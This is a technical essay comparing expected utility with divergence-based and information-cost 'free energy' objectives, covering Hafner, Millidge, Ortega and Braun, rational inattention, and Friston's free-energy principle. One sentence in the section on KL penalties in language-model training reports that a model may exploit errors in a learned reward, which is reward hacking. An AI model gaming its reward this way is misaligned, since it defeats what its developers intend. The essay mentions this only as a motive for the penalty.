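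No assignment of utilities can reproduce these preferences, so the agent must be using a different rule of choice from an expected-utility maximiser. The agent ranks the lottery with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 above getting either the best state or the worst state for certain. The lottery is a mixture of those two options, and an expected-utility maximiser never ranks a mixture above both of its components. The ranking also violates the independence axiom.

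The ranking is foolish if the target represents how good each state is, because the agent then gives up a certain best outcome for nothing. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, instead takes the target to mean that a moderately preferred outcome should occur some of the time, in proportion to that preference. On this reading, the target specifies how often the "worst" state should occur, so "worst" is no longer the right word for it.

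The scale $\alpha$ now affects the agent's choices, which it did not do under the cross-entropy objective. With $\alpha=\ln 4$, the even gamble scores 1.39 bits and the sure best state 0.39, so the agent is no longer indifferent between them. An observer could learn something about $\alpha$ from the agent's choices. Wentworth had hoped that bits would give utility a natural unit. They do so here by fixing the rate at which the agent trades utility for unpredictability, but only because the agent no longer maximises expected utility.

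### When the two rules agree

The rules rank actions identically whenever every available action leaves the same entropy, which is why they agree on the first three rows of the table. Hafner and colleagues mention that deterministic environments meet this condition, as do those where the amount of noise is the same whatever the agent does. Even in these environments, the condition can fail if the agent can randomise its actions, because randomising adds entropy.

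A very sharp target has nearly the same effect. Millidge and colleagues state that the two objectives become identical in the limit of a highly peaked target, and Hafner and colleagues say that the objective reduces to expected utility once the target outweighs the entropy. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), a paper on training language models, shows the same limit for an agent that maximises reward plus a weighted entropy bonus. As the weight falls to zero, the equivalent target puts all its probability on the course of action with the highest reward.

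The closer the options are in expected utility, the sharper the target must be for the agent to choose the better one. Entropy over $n$ outcomes never exceeds $\log_2 n$ bits, so the entropy bonus cannot overturn an advantage in expected utility larger than $\ln n/\alpha$. For example, a gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best state and a 0.6 chance of the worst has a lower expected utility than the sure middle state, 0.8 against 1, but an entropy of 0.97 bits. The agent that minimises divergence takes the gamble until each unit of utility multiplies a state's target probability by about 29, compared with 2 in the original example. The sure middle state and the even gamble have equal expected utility, so the agent prefers the gamble by one bit for every $\alpha$.

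### One divergence for perception and action

Hafner and colleagues apply the divergence objective to beliefs as well as actions. Their "actual" distribution covers everything the agent observes and its latent variables, such as its estimate of a hidden state. The target distribution covers the same variables and represents both a model of the world and the agent's preferences. The agent adjusts whatever it controls to bring the actual distribution closer to the target. It cannot change past observations, so for the past it can only revise its beliefs, and the objective reduces to a standard method of approximate Bayesian inference. It can influence future observations, so the same divergence also guides its actions.

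Different choices of latent variables and target distribution produce familiar objectives. Treating states or model parameters as latent variables adds a reward for information gain. Treating actions as latent variables, with a target that predicts them from their results, adds empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments.

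Hafner and colleagues argue that a target distribution is a more general starting point than a utility function, since every system has a distribution but not every system has a utility function for which it is optimal. They also acknowledge that the divergence can describe any system that has settled down, "trivially by choosing its actual distribution as the target". This weakens their argument, because a target read off from behaviour gives zero divergence whatever the system does. Such a target explains no more than a utility function constructed afterwards to fit a policy, so the framework makes predictions only when the target is specified independently of the behaviour.

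Matching a target distribution can include expected utility as a special case. Hafner and colleagues replace the fixed target with $e^{r(x)}P_a(x)$, the agent's own outcome distribution reweighted by reward. The two copies of $P_a$ cancel in the divergence, which removes the entropy bonus and leaves minus the expected reward. This works because their framework allows targets that do not sum to one. Dividing by the sum, which depends on the action, would add the logarithm of the average of $e^{r}$ to the divergence, and every certain outcome would then score zero, however good or bad. The special case therefore needs a target that changes with the agent's action and is not a probability distribution, so the target no longer describes a world that the agent is trying to match.

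### Which variables the agent counts

Suppose the target gives outcomes A and B a probability of one half each. Making A certain gives a divergence of 1 bit from the target, while tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B gives a divergence of 0, so the agent prefers to toss.

The coin can also be counted as part of the outcome, as in Wentworth's enlarged world. It is tossed in either case, and the agent has no preference about how it lands. Each of the four possible outcomes then has a target probability of 1/4. Making A certain gives A with heads or A with tails, and letting the coin decide gives A with heads or B with tails. Both lotteries have a divergence of 1 bit from the target, so the agent is indifferent between them.

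An identity that Millidge and colleagues use for observations and hidden states shows where the bit went. For an outcome $x$ and a coin result $c$,

$$KL\big(P(x,c)\,\|\,Q(x,c)\big)=KL\big(P(x)\,\|\,Q(x)\big)+\sum_x P(x)\,KL\big(P(c\mid x)\,\|\,Q(c\mid x)\big).$$

When A is certain, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, because the outcome reveals nothing about the coin. When the coin decides, the first term is 0 and the second is 1, because anyone who sees A knows that the coin landed heads, while heads and tails are still equally likely under the target. Millidge and colleagues point out that the second term is never negative, and conclude that minimising the divergence over all the variables is a reasonable proxy for minimising it over the observations alone. The divergence over all the variables is indeed an upper bound, but an upper bound need not preserve a ranking. Here the two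 terms sum to 1 in both cases, so the options tie, although the divergence over the observations alone is lower when the coin decides.

The cross-entropy objective avoids this problem because adding the coin lengthens both descriptions by one bit, so the two actions still tie. Wentworth defended his equivalence by including every source of chance in the description, which makes the two objectives agree. This defence creates a difficulty for anyone who offers the divergence objective as a rival to expected utility, because it differs from expected utility only when the description omits some causes of the outcome.

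A defender can answer that the choice of variables is part of the goal. Millidge lists three design choices that determine an objective: the variables in the agent's model, the choice between the two rules, and how the model encodes value. This is consistent, but it means that whoever states the goal has to specify more. With a utility function, they could leave out a coin that the agent doesn't care about without affecting any choice.

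### Targets with several peaks

Millidge and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a simulation. Their target is the sum of two bell curves, with means of 1 and 4 and variances of 1 and 0.4. They optimise another distribution made of two bell curves by adjusting its means and variances. This distribution collapses into an extremely sharp spike at the target's highest point under the cross-entropy objective, but matches the target almost exactly under the divergence objective.

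The simulation has no environment and no actions, so it represents an agent that can produce any distribution of the same form as its target. Less flexible agents may not spread out at all. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that minimising the divergence with the agent's distribution first tends to fit the dominant peak and may neglect the others. The score penalises the agent heavily for producing outcomes that the target makes very improbable, but only lightly for missing some that the target makes probable. An agent limited to a single narrow bell curve therefore scores better by centring it on one peak than by centring it between two.

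This contrast also arises in practice when engineers train language models to solve problems. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward inherently leads to convergence on a few kinds of answer. It supports this with a simplified problem in which a policy picks an outcome and receives its reward, which rules out poor exploration as the cause. *FlowRL* (2025) instead trains a model to minimise its divergence from a target distribution that weights each line of reasoning by its reward. *GFlowRL* (2026) reports a test with a three-peaked target in which a reward-maximising method had begun to concentrate on one peak after 500 training steps, while its own method was already picking up the multi-peaked shape after 100.

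These results show that the two objectives behave differently in training, as the equations imply, but they don't show that a designer who wants varied answers has to give up expected utility. The reward in these methods scores one answer at a time. A utility function that scored a whole batch could value a varied batch more than a repetitive one, and an agent that maximised the expected value of that function would then produce varied answers.

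### Probability matching

When one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, the best policy is to always choose the first, but people often choose the second on about 10% of trials. Millidge and colleagues propose that this "probability matching" is the natural result of minimising a divergence rather than simple irrationality.

The explanation depends on an unspecified target distribution. If the target is over the choices themselves, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two options, then an agent that minimises divergence will choose them at those rates. But such a target assumes the result, because it means the agent wants to choose each option as often as that option yields a reward.

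Suppose instead that the target covers getting a reward, which is presumably what the person cares about. If the two options pay off 90% and 10% of the time, someone who picks the better one 90% of the time wins with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The divergence objective produces this behaviour only if the target probability of winning is 0.82. With a target of 0.9 or more, the agent always picks the better option, like an expected-utility maximiser. The required target also changes with the task. When the options pay off 70% and 30% of the time, a person who matches wins with probability 0.58, while an agent that kept its target of 0.82 would always pick the better option.

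Building the target distribution over choices from their expected rewards works somewhat better. With expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, weighting each choice by $e^{\alpha u}$ gives odds of nine to one when $\alpha$ is about 2.75. In the 70% and 30% task, the same $\alpha$ gives odds of three to one, so the agent picks the better option 75% of the time. This is close to the 70% that probability matching predicts, and an experiment that varied the payoffs could distinguish the two.

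Millidge and colleagues also suggest that matching is useful in changing environments, because trying the poorer option provides information. Other researchers had already explained matching as a search for patterns in the sequence. Neither explanation specifically supports the divergence objective, since an expected-utility maximiser who plans over many trials would also sample the poorer option if the odds might shift. Millidge and colleagues report no new experiment and call for tests of which objective people follow.

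### Goals that no fixed reward can express

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience how to collect reward. The standard problem assigns a fixed reward $r(s,a)$ to each pair of state $s$ and action $a$. A policy determines the frequency $d(s,a)$ of each pair, and its value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies, $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove a theorem about agents that instead minimise a convex function of $d$, meaning a function whose value at the average of two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. Examples are the divergence of $d$ from an expert's frequencies and minus the entropy of $d$, which an agent minimises by visiting every pair equally often.

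Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some environments and some convex functions, no fixed reward has the same set of best policies as the function. Any fixed reward has at least one best policy that involves no randomness, while a convex function may have none. For example, suppose an environment has one state and two actions, and the goal is to take each action half the time. If one action has a higher reward, the best policy is always to choose it. If the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, so no fixed reward makes the even split the only best policy.

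A reward that changes over time can still lead the agent to the target distribution. At each round, Zahavy and colleagues set the reward to minus the slope of the convex function at the average frequencies so far, and an ordinary learning algorithm maximises it. For the divergence, this reward is $\ln(d_E/d)$ plus a constant, where $d_E$ is the target frequency. If the target is 50% for each option and the agent has chosen A 60% of the time, the varying part is −0.18 for A and +0.22 for B, so the agent switches to B. They prove that the average of the policies converges to a solution if both the learner and the rule that sets the rewards perform well enough over time. With the algorithms they analyse, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

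The frequencies in this theorem are expectations, and *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) shows that optimising them can give a different result from optimising the frequencies in actual runs. Suppose one policy alternates between A and B, and another tosses a coin at the start and then repeats the same action. Both have expected frequencies of one half, so both have zero divergence from an even target. But every run of the second policy is all A or all B, a divergence of 1 bit. With a fixed reward, averaging the frequencies before or after scoring them gives the same result, but with divergence and entropy the order matters. Mutti and colleagues give the example of an investor who can use a trading strategy only once, so its average over imaginary repetitions is irrelevant. They prove an upper bound on the loss from optimising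 expected frequencies instead of actual ones. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so the loss can be largest when there is only one.

They also show that the single-run problem, for runs of limited length, is equivalent to an ordinary reward problem with an enlarged set of states. Each finished run has its own divergence, so the divergence is a utility function over histories. Zahavy and colleagues therefore rule out a fixed reward for each state and action, but not expected utility over whole histories, which is less restrictive. An expected-utility maximiser can strictly prefer alternating between A and B to repeating either one, but it cannot strictly prefer a coin toss at the start between "always A" and "always B" to both of those options. An agent that minimises divergence from an even target over those two histories does strictly prefer the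 coin toss.

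## Expected utility with a price on information processing

The information-cost free energy keeps the utility function and subtracts a penalty for deliberation. The penalty is a KL divergence that measures how far deliberation moves the agent's choice probabilities from their defaults. It does not involve a target for the world. The idea belongs to the study of bounded rationality, which the economist Herbert Simon began in the 1950s by asking how agents with limited time, memory and computing power choose.

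### Axioms that tie utility to probability

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, start from an agent's behaviour and treat its choice probabilities as evidence of what it wants. They place three requirements on the utility gained from an event:

- It is a real number that depends only on the event's probability.
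- Gains add up. Coffee and a croissant together bring the gain from the coffee plus the gain from the croissant given the coffee.
- A more probable event brings a larger gain.

The probability of two events together is a product, while their utility gain is a sum, and the only increasing functions that turn products into sums are logarithms. The axioms therefore force the conversion law

$$u(A\mid B)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln P(A\mid B),$$

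where $\beta$ is any positive number. An agent that chooses coffee three times as often as tea must assign coffee $\ln 3/\beta$, or about $1.1/\beta$, more utility.

Wentworth's translation uses the same logarithm, but his distribution describes the outcomes an agent wants, whereas the distribution here describes what the agent does. His agent still picks the best action every time. Here, an agent that always picked one option would have to assign the others a utility of minus infinity, which the first axiom forbids, so perfect rationality is only a limiting case.

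An expected-utility theorist has no reason to accept the third axiom. A utility maximiser with a slight preference for coffee will order it every time, so its choice frequencies show which drink it prefers but not by how much. The axioms also give "coffee or tea" a higher utility than either drink, because it is more probable than either. If the agent likes the two drinks equally, the difference is $\ln 2/\beta$, whereas in expected utility theory an even gamble between them is worth exactly as much as either drink. The conversion law follows from the axioms, but the axioms already depart from expected utility.

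### The free energy and a choice between two options

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, apply the law to an agent that has default choice probabilities $P_0$ and then receives a task with utilities $U$. Adding the new utilities to those implied by the defaults leads to the objective

$$F(P)=\sum_x P(x)\,U(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)}.$$

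The first term is expected utility and the second is the penalty for information processing. The sum in the second term is the divergence in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one bit is 0.69 nats), and $1/\beta$ is the utility subtracted per nat. Ortega and Braun motivate the penalty by comparing deliberation to compressing a gas. Compressing a gas into a fraction $p$ of its volume takes work proportional to $-\ln p$, and they liken deliberation to concentrating probability on fewer options.

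The choice probabilities that maximise $F$, and the value that they achieve, are

$$P(x)=\frac{P_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z},\qquad F=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z,\qquad Z=\sum_x P_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}.$$

Take two options with utilities 1 and 0 and default probabilities of one half each.

| $\beta$ | Chance of the better option | Information charge | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.025 | 0.525 |
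| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.131 | 0.863 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.035 | 0.965 |

The chance of choosing the better option equals the expected utility, so the free energy is the second column minus the third. At $\beta=1$, choosing the better option with certainty takes one bit, which subtracts 0.69 and leaves a free energy of 0.31. Keeping to the defaults subtracts nothing and leaves 0.5. Choosing the better option 73% of the time gives the maximum, 0.62.

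As $\beta$ grows, the penalty on processing information shrinks, the agent almost always picks the best option, and the free energy approaches the highest utility. As $\beta$ falls to zero, the agent keeps to its default behaviour and the free energy approaches the expected utility of that behaviour.

The agent's choice depends on the default probabilities as well as the utilities. The odds between two options are their default odds multiplied by $e^{\beta \Delta U}$, where $\Delta U$ is the difference in utility. With $\beta=1$ and $\Delta U=1$, lowering the default probability of the better option from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the probability that the agent chooses it from 73% to 23%.

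### Deliberation as random search

Ortega and colleagues connect the formula to a search procedure that fits their example of the heap of straws. The agent draws an option at random from its defaults and accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(U(x)-U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is the highest utility available. Otherwise it draws again. In the two-option example with $\beta=1$, it always accepts the better option and accepts the worse one 37% of the time. It needs 1.46 draws on average and ends up with the better option 73% of the time, which matches the formula. With $\beta=5$, it accepts the worse option less than 1% of the time and needs 1.99 draws on average.

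The procedure never has to compare all the options. In a simulation with a million policies, Ortega and colleagues found that the number of draws grew roughly in proportion to $\beta$, and that each extra draw added less utility. The size of the set doesn't affect the number of draws as long as the proportions of good and bad options stay the same.

The agent needs to know the highest utility, $U^*$, before it starts. Setting $U^*$ too low distorts the choice probabilities. If the estimate is too high, the agent needs more draws on average, about 148 times as many when $\beta=5$ and the estimate is one unit too high.

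### Whether the charge measures computing costs

The theory's claim to describe limited agents depends on whether the divergence tracks the resources that deliberation uses, and in general it doesn't. Suppose an agent has to press the left button if a 300-digit number is even and the right button if it is odd. In a second task, it has to press left if the number has an even number of prime factors and right otherwise. In both tasks, deliberation moves the probabilities from one half each to certainty, so the divergence is one bit. But the first task only requires reading the last digit, while the second may require an enormous calculation. The divergence is zero for an agent that keeps to its defaults, even if the default behaviour is hard to compute.

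Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the exact relationship between their information constraints and computing time or memory. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) defends the divergence as "a proxy for any resource measure", on the grounds that the use of any resource must increase with the amount of information processed. This defence would be good if agents differed only in how much of one kind of processing they did, but it fails for the two button tasks, which require the same amount of information and very different amounts of work.

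The match is loose even for the random search. At $\beta=1$ the logarithm of the average number of draws is 0.38, while the divergence is 0.11 nats. They differ because the number of draws depends on the largest ratio between the new and default probabilities, whereas the divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) makes the more modest claim that the divergence is one important cost function among several that a theory of bounded rationality could use.

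### Rational inattention

The same formula arises when the penalty is on gathering evidence instead of on thinking. In rational inattention, the economist Christopher Sims's framework, an agent doesn't know how good its options are and decides how much to find out. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2011) gives the example of an employer who can interview candidates before hiring one. The employer chooses what to ask and loses $\lambda$ in utility for each unit of mutual information between the candidates' true values and the final choice. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another.

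If the candidates' true values are $v_1, v_2,\dots$, the best strategy hires candidate $i$ with probability

$$P(i\mid v)=\frac{p_i\,e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{v_j/\lambda}}.$$

This is Ortega and Braun's solution with $\beta=1/\lambda$, except that the optimisation determines the defaults $p_i$. Each $p_i$ is the overall chance of hiring candidate $i$, averaged over all the values the employer thinks possible.

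Suppose that one of two candidates is worth 1 and the other 0, and that $\lambda=1$. If each is equally likely to be the better one, the employer hires the better candidate 73% of the time, as in the earlier example. But if the first candidate is the better one with probability 0.9, or any probability above 73%, the employer hires that candidate without an interview, because no evidence is worth its price. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) calls the options that have a positive chance of being chosen the agent's "consideration set". The second candidate is no longer in that set, which could not happen if the candidate had a positive default probability fixed in advance.

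Duplicate options show why the source of the defaults matters. If an exact copy of the worse option is added to the original two-option example and the defaults become one third each, the chance of choosing the better option falls from 73% to 58%, even though the copy adds no real alternative. Rational inattention avoids this by treating the copies as one option. Ortega and colleagues can also avoid it, but only by requiring the two copies to split the worse option's original default probability.

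Rational inattention is closer to expected utility than the free energy is. When the two candidates are equally promising, an interview that favours the first leaves the employer 73% confident that the first is better, and given this belief, hiring the first maximises expected utility. The employer's choices look random to an observer who knows the candidates' true values, but the randomness comes from imperfect evidence. The employer never ranks a coin toss between the candidates above both of them.

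Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, combine the two approaches by training a default policy alongside the agent's own policy, without giving the default the goal as input. A simulated walker moves its limbs in much the same way wherever it is going, so the default learns to walk and the agent is penalized only for steering. The average divergence from such a default is an upper bound on the mutual information between the hidden goal and the agent's actions. On some tasks, agents trained significantly faster with a learned default than without one.

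### Control as inference

A further reading of the formula turns planning into a problem of drawing conclusions from evidence. As Galashov and colleagues explain, researchers in this tradition treat reward as the logarithm of a likelihood. Imagine an event called "success", which occurs with probability $e^{\beta(U(x)-U^*)}$ if the agent takes option $x$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(x\mid\text{success})\propto P_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}.$$

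In the two-option example with $\beta=1$, success is certain after the better option and has probability 0.37 after the worse one. Somebody who learned that the agent had succeeded would be 73% confident that it had taken the better option. The agent assumes that it will succeed and uses the resulting probabilities to choose, so it takes the better option with probability 0.73. The random search does the same calculation, with acceptance in place of success.

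The method needs care when chance also affects the outcome. Suppose an action leads to a fair coin toss that pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Conditioning on success raises the probability of heads to 73%, as if the agent could influence the coin. Ortega and Braun's 2011 paper calls an agent of this kind risk-seeking. It values an action at

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\ln\sum_x P(x\mid a)\,e^{\mu U(x)},$$

where $\mu$ plays the part of $\beta$ for the environment. With $\mu=1$ the coin toss is worth 0.62, so the agent prefers it to a certain 0.5. With $\mu=-1$ the coin toss is worth 0.38, and the agent prefers the certain 0.5. As $\mu$ approaches zero the value becomes ordinary expected utility, and as it falls towards minus infinity the agent considers only the worst case. For small $\mu$, the value is roughly the expected utility plus $\mu/2$ times the variance. (Their printed formula has a minus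 sign, which contradicts their own explanation.)

Such an agent responds to more than the average of $U$, but if $\mu$ is fixed, it still maximises expected utility, with a differently curved utility function. The formula ranks actions exactly as the average of $e^{\mu U}$ does when $\mu$ is positive, and exactly as the average of $-e^{\mu U}$ does when $\mu$ is negative.

The conflict appears when $\mu$ varies between sources of chance. Ortega and colleagues suggest that people in Ellsberg's experiment discount the box with unknown proportions because they distrust their model of it. If winning is worth 1, a person might use $\mu$ near zero for the known box and $\mu=-1$ for the unknown one. The boxes are then worth 0.5 and 0.38 whichever colour wins, so the person bets on the known box both times, as most people do and no expected-utility maximiser does. Economists have studied related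 preferences, in which a KL term represents doubt about a model.

### The KL penalty in training language models

Developers of language models use the information-cost free energy on a large scale. Its penalty serves to keep a model close to behaviour they already know, not to save computation. The options are possible responses to a prompt, the utility is a reward, and the defaults come from a reference model, often an earlier version of the model in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model may exploit errors in a reward learned from human judgements if it maximises that reward alone. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the result of optimising with the penalty much as control as inference does, as a generalised Bayesian update with the reference model as the prior.

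The penalty is still used, but not universally. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, includes it in the training objective and notes that the best strength varies by subject, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can give better results. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (November 2026) reports that some recent methods omit the penalty to allow larger changes, while other work finds that a well-designed one improves both reasoning and stability.

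*CARE-RFT* (2026) attributes the trade-off to the influence of the defaults. In its experiments, the penalty preserved the model's factual accuracy and the match between its confidence and its accuracy, but limited gains in reasoning, because the penalty grows without limit for responses that the reference model almost never gives. Under the solution formula, a response with a default probability of one in a million reaches a probability of about one half only if its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by about 13.8 times the penalty per nat.

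None of this depends on the penalty measuring computing effort. A language model does about as much computation to produce a likely word as an unlikely one. The penalty is useful when the reference model contains information about good behaviour that the reward lacks, and harmful when the reference model would rarely produce the best responses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward itself. A designer who maximises expected utility could therefore use the penalty in case they have written down the wrong utility function.

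### The case for and against a replacement

Considered as a rule for ranking choice probabilities, the free energy differs from expected utility. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out an identity that makes the difference plain:

$$F(P)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z-\frac{1}{\beta}KL(P\,\|\,P^*),$$

where $P^*$ is the solution. Maximising the free energy is thus the same as applying the divergence objective to the agent's own actions, with $P^*$ as the target, and it leads to the same preference for mixtures, which expected utility theory rules out. At $\beta=1$ the better option for certain scores 0.31, the worse one for certain scores −0.69, and the mixture of 73% and 27% scores 0.62. Expected utility theory also has no place for the defaults, which can make the agent choose the worse option most of the time.

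A defender of expected utility can point out that the utility function is still there, and that a careful model would include the utility lost to deliberation in the outcome. Including it changes the prediction. In the random search with two equally likely options, suppose that each draw reduces utility by $c$. An agent that has drawn the worse option and continues until it finds the better one gains 1, but needs two more draws on average, which reduce utility by $2c$. An expected-utility maximiser therefore keeps drawing until it finds the better option if $c$ is below one half, and accepts whatever it draws first if $c$ is above one half. It ends up with the better option always in the first case and half the time in the second. Accepting the worse option at random is optimal only when $c$ is exactly one half, because the agent is then indifferent. Including the utility lost to search therefore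 gives no reason to follow the free-energy formula.

Ortega and colleagues reply that an agent cannot fully account for its own deliberation costs in this way. Working out the best stopping rule also takes deliberation, which must itself be accounted for, and so on. To escape the regress, they suppose that the agent tries to maximise $U$ until it runs out of resources at a moment it cannot foresee. The agent never calculates a free energy, but to an outside observer it looks as if it were trading utility against information. The regress is a problem for any theory that requires perfect reasoning about the costs of reasoning. But on this account the agent still aims to maximise utility, and the free energy describes how far it gets. The theory could therefore replace expected utility as a description of limited agents, if tests confirm the choice frequencies it predicts, but not as a standard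 of good choice.

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, offer a reason to randomise that has nothing to do with effort. They prove that maximising the free energy is equivalent to playing a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent first fixes its choice probabilities. The adversary then subtracts a cost $C(x)$ from the utility of each option and pays a penalty of $\sum_x P_0(x)\,e^{\beta C(x)}$ for doing so. Its best reply is

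$$C(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P(x)}{\beta P_0(x)},$$

so it charges most for the options whose probabilities the agent has raised furthest above their defaults.

In the two-option example with $\beta=1$, the adversary subtracts 0.38 from the utility of the better option and adds 0.62 to that of the worse one, because the addition reduces its own penalty. Both options are then worth 0.62. If the agent chose the better option for certain, the adversary would subtract 0.69 from it and leave the agent with 0.31. The agent therefore protects itself by spreading its choices across both options.

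This explains why an agent might prefer a mixture to each of its parts, but it does so by assuming a hostile environment rather than limited resources. An agent that faces no adversary loses expected utility by preparing for one. If the adversary is real, game theory already covers the case, since expected-utility maximisers who play against each other also randomise at equilibrium.

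## The free-energy principle and the idea that goals are predictions

In Ortega and Braun's theory, an agent still has a utility function, and the penalty on processing information only limits how well the agent pursues it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposes to do without a utility function. On his account, an animal that keeps warm has a world-model in which it is warm, and it moves until what it senses matches that model. He also uses the term "free energy", but for a different quantity, a measure of how badly an animal's beliefs and observations fit its world-model. His proposal combines the free-energy principle, which is a general claim about every system that persists, with active inference, which is a method for building models of particular agents.

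### What the principle says about things that persist

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, ask what a thing must do, given that it exists. The usual derivation makes three assumptions, which de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, sets out for engineers:

- The states of the system and its surroundings change under fixed forces plus random noise.
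- The probabilities of these states settle into a steady distribution, even though energy keeps flowing through the system. A living body, for example, spends nearly all its time within a narrow range of temperatures.
- A "Markov blanket" separates the inside from the outside. It consists of sensory states and active states, and anyone who knew these would learn nothing more about the outside from the internal states.

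A system that keeps its form has to return from states it rarely occupies. Its internal and active states therefore tend to move towards more probable configurations, which means lower surprise. If each internal state stands for a probability distribution over external states, an observer can describe this movement as improving the system's beliefs. De Vries acknowledges that the dynamics do not require this interpretation.

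Surprise in this argument is relative to the distribution that the system settles into, so any system that settles down counts as avoiding surprise. Hafner and colleagues had acknowledged the same problem with divergence. Friston and colleagues accept much of this. They call the principle "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which is no guide to throwing a ball. In their view, a researcher has a falsifiable theory only after committing to a specific world-model for a specific system. In active inference, the modeller makes this commitment by writing down a world-model that includes the observations the agent prefers, and then calculates what the agent will believe and do.

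### How belief and action each lower free energy

Let $p(s,o)$ be the probability that a world-model gives to a hidden state $s$ together with an observation $o$. The surprise of the observation is $-\log_2 p(o)$, and calculating $p(o)$ means adding up $p(s,o)$ over every hidden state. This is often impossible. De Vries gives the example of a model with 80 unknown parameters that can each take ten values, for which the sum has $10^{80}$ terms. Variational free energy avoids the sum by using a trial belief $q(s)$:

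$$F(q,o)=\sum_s q(s)\log_2\frac{q(s)}{p(s,o)}.$$

Since $p(s,o)=p(s\mid o)\,p(o)$, this is the same as

$$F(q,o)=-\log_2 p(o)+KL\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big).$$

The divergence is never negative, so the free energy is never smaller than the surprise. The two are equal when $q$ is the exact belief given by Bayes' rule.

For example, a lizard's world-model might assign a probability of 0.8 to its body being warm enough and 0.2 to its being too cold. Its temperature sense signals "warm" with probability 0.9 in the first state and 0.2 in the second, so the overall probability is 0.76 for a "warm" signal and 0.24 for a "cold" one. The lizard receives a "cold" signal.

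| Stage | Report | Belief that the body is too cold | Surprise in bits | Free energy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change of belief | cold | 0.20 | 2.06 | 2.72 |
| After updating the belief | cold | 0.67 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| After basking and updating again | warm | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The lizard removes the divergence of 0.66 bits by changing its belief, but this cannot bring its free energy below the surprise of the report. To lower its free energy further, the lizard has to change the report, so it moves to a sunny rock. Its goal of staying warm enters the calculation as the probability of 0.8 in its world-model.

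The lizard could also reduce its surprise by staying in the shade and adjusting its world-model until "cold" had a probability of 0.95. Each "cold" report would then carry only 0.07 bits of surprise, less than the basking lizard's 0.40 bits. The theory predicts basking only if something stops the lizard from learning that it is usually cold. Friston's supporters usually say that evolution has fixed expectations such as being warm.

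### Two kinds of free energy

Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, compare this quantity with the information-cost free energy. In formal terms each can be converted into the other. If one replaces $p(s,o)$ in the definition of $F$ by default probabilities weighted by utility, $P_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}$, and uses natural logarithms, the result is

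$$\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{P_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}=-\beta\left[\sum_x q(x)\,U(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{P_0(x)}\right].$$

The bracket contains Ortega and Braun's free energy, so minimising one maximises the other. Bayes' rule is the special case in which $\beta$ is 1, the defaults are the prior beliefs, and the "utility" of a hidden state is the logarithm of the probability of the observation given that state.

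Gottwald and Braun argue that the two quantities nevertheless have different purposes. The version that penalises information processing describes a real trade-off. Variational free energy is a measure of error, used to find a Bayesian belief without computing the full sum. Any other measure with its minimum in the same place would also work. If the lizard used $\beta=2$ to form its belief, it would count the "cold" report twice and become 94% confident that it was too cold, when the evidence supports only 67%. This would be a mistake in a belief, whereas in a choice a higher $\beta$ only means that information processing is penalised less.

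### Merging a goal with a world-model

The lizard on its rock reacts to one report at a time. To plan, it would need to forecast the results of different actions, and a lizard trapped in a cellar ought to forecast that it will be cold. According to Gottwald and Braun, active-inference models therefore start with two distributions, a world-model and a target distribution over future observations. The modeller merges them into a single function and then minimises the free energy. Bayesian inference does not determine how to merge them, and researchers have proposed several methods.

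One method multiplies the world-model by the target. Gottwald and Braun show that this is a case of control as inference, with the logarithm of the target probability as the reward. The agent chooses each action in proportion to its default probability times the average target probability of its outcomes. In the example with target probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, the even gamble between the worst and best states has an average target probability of 5/14, while the certain option of the middle state has 4/14. An agent with equal default probabilities therefore chooses the gamble with probability 5/9, although the two options have the same average code length and the same expected utility.

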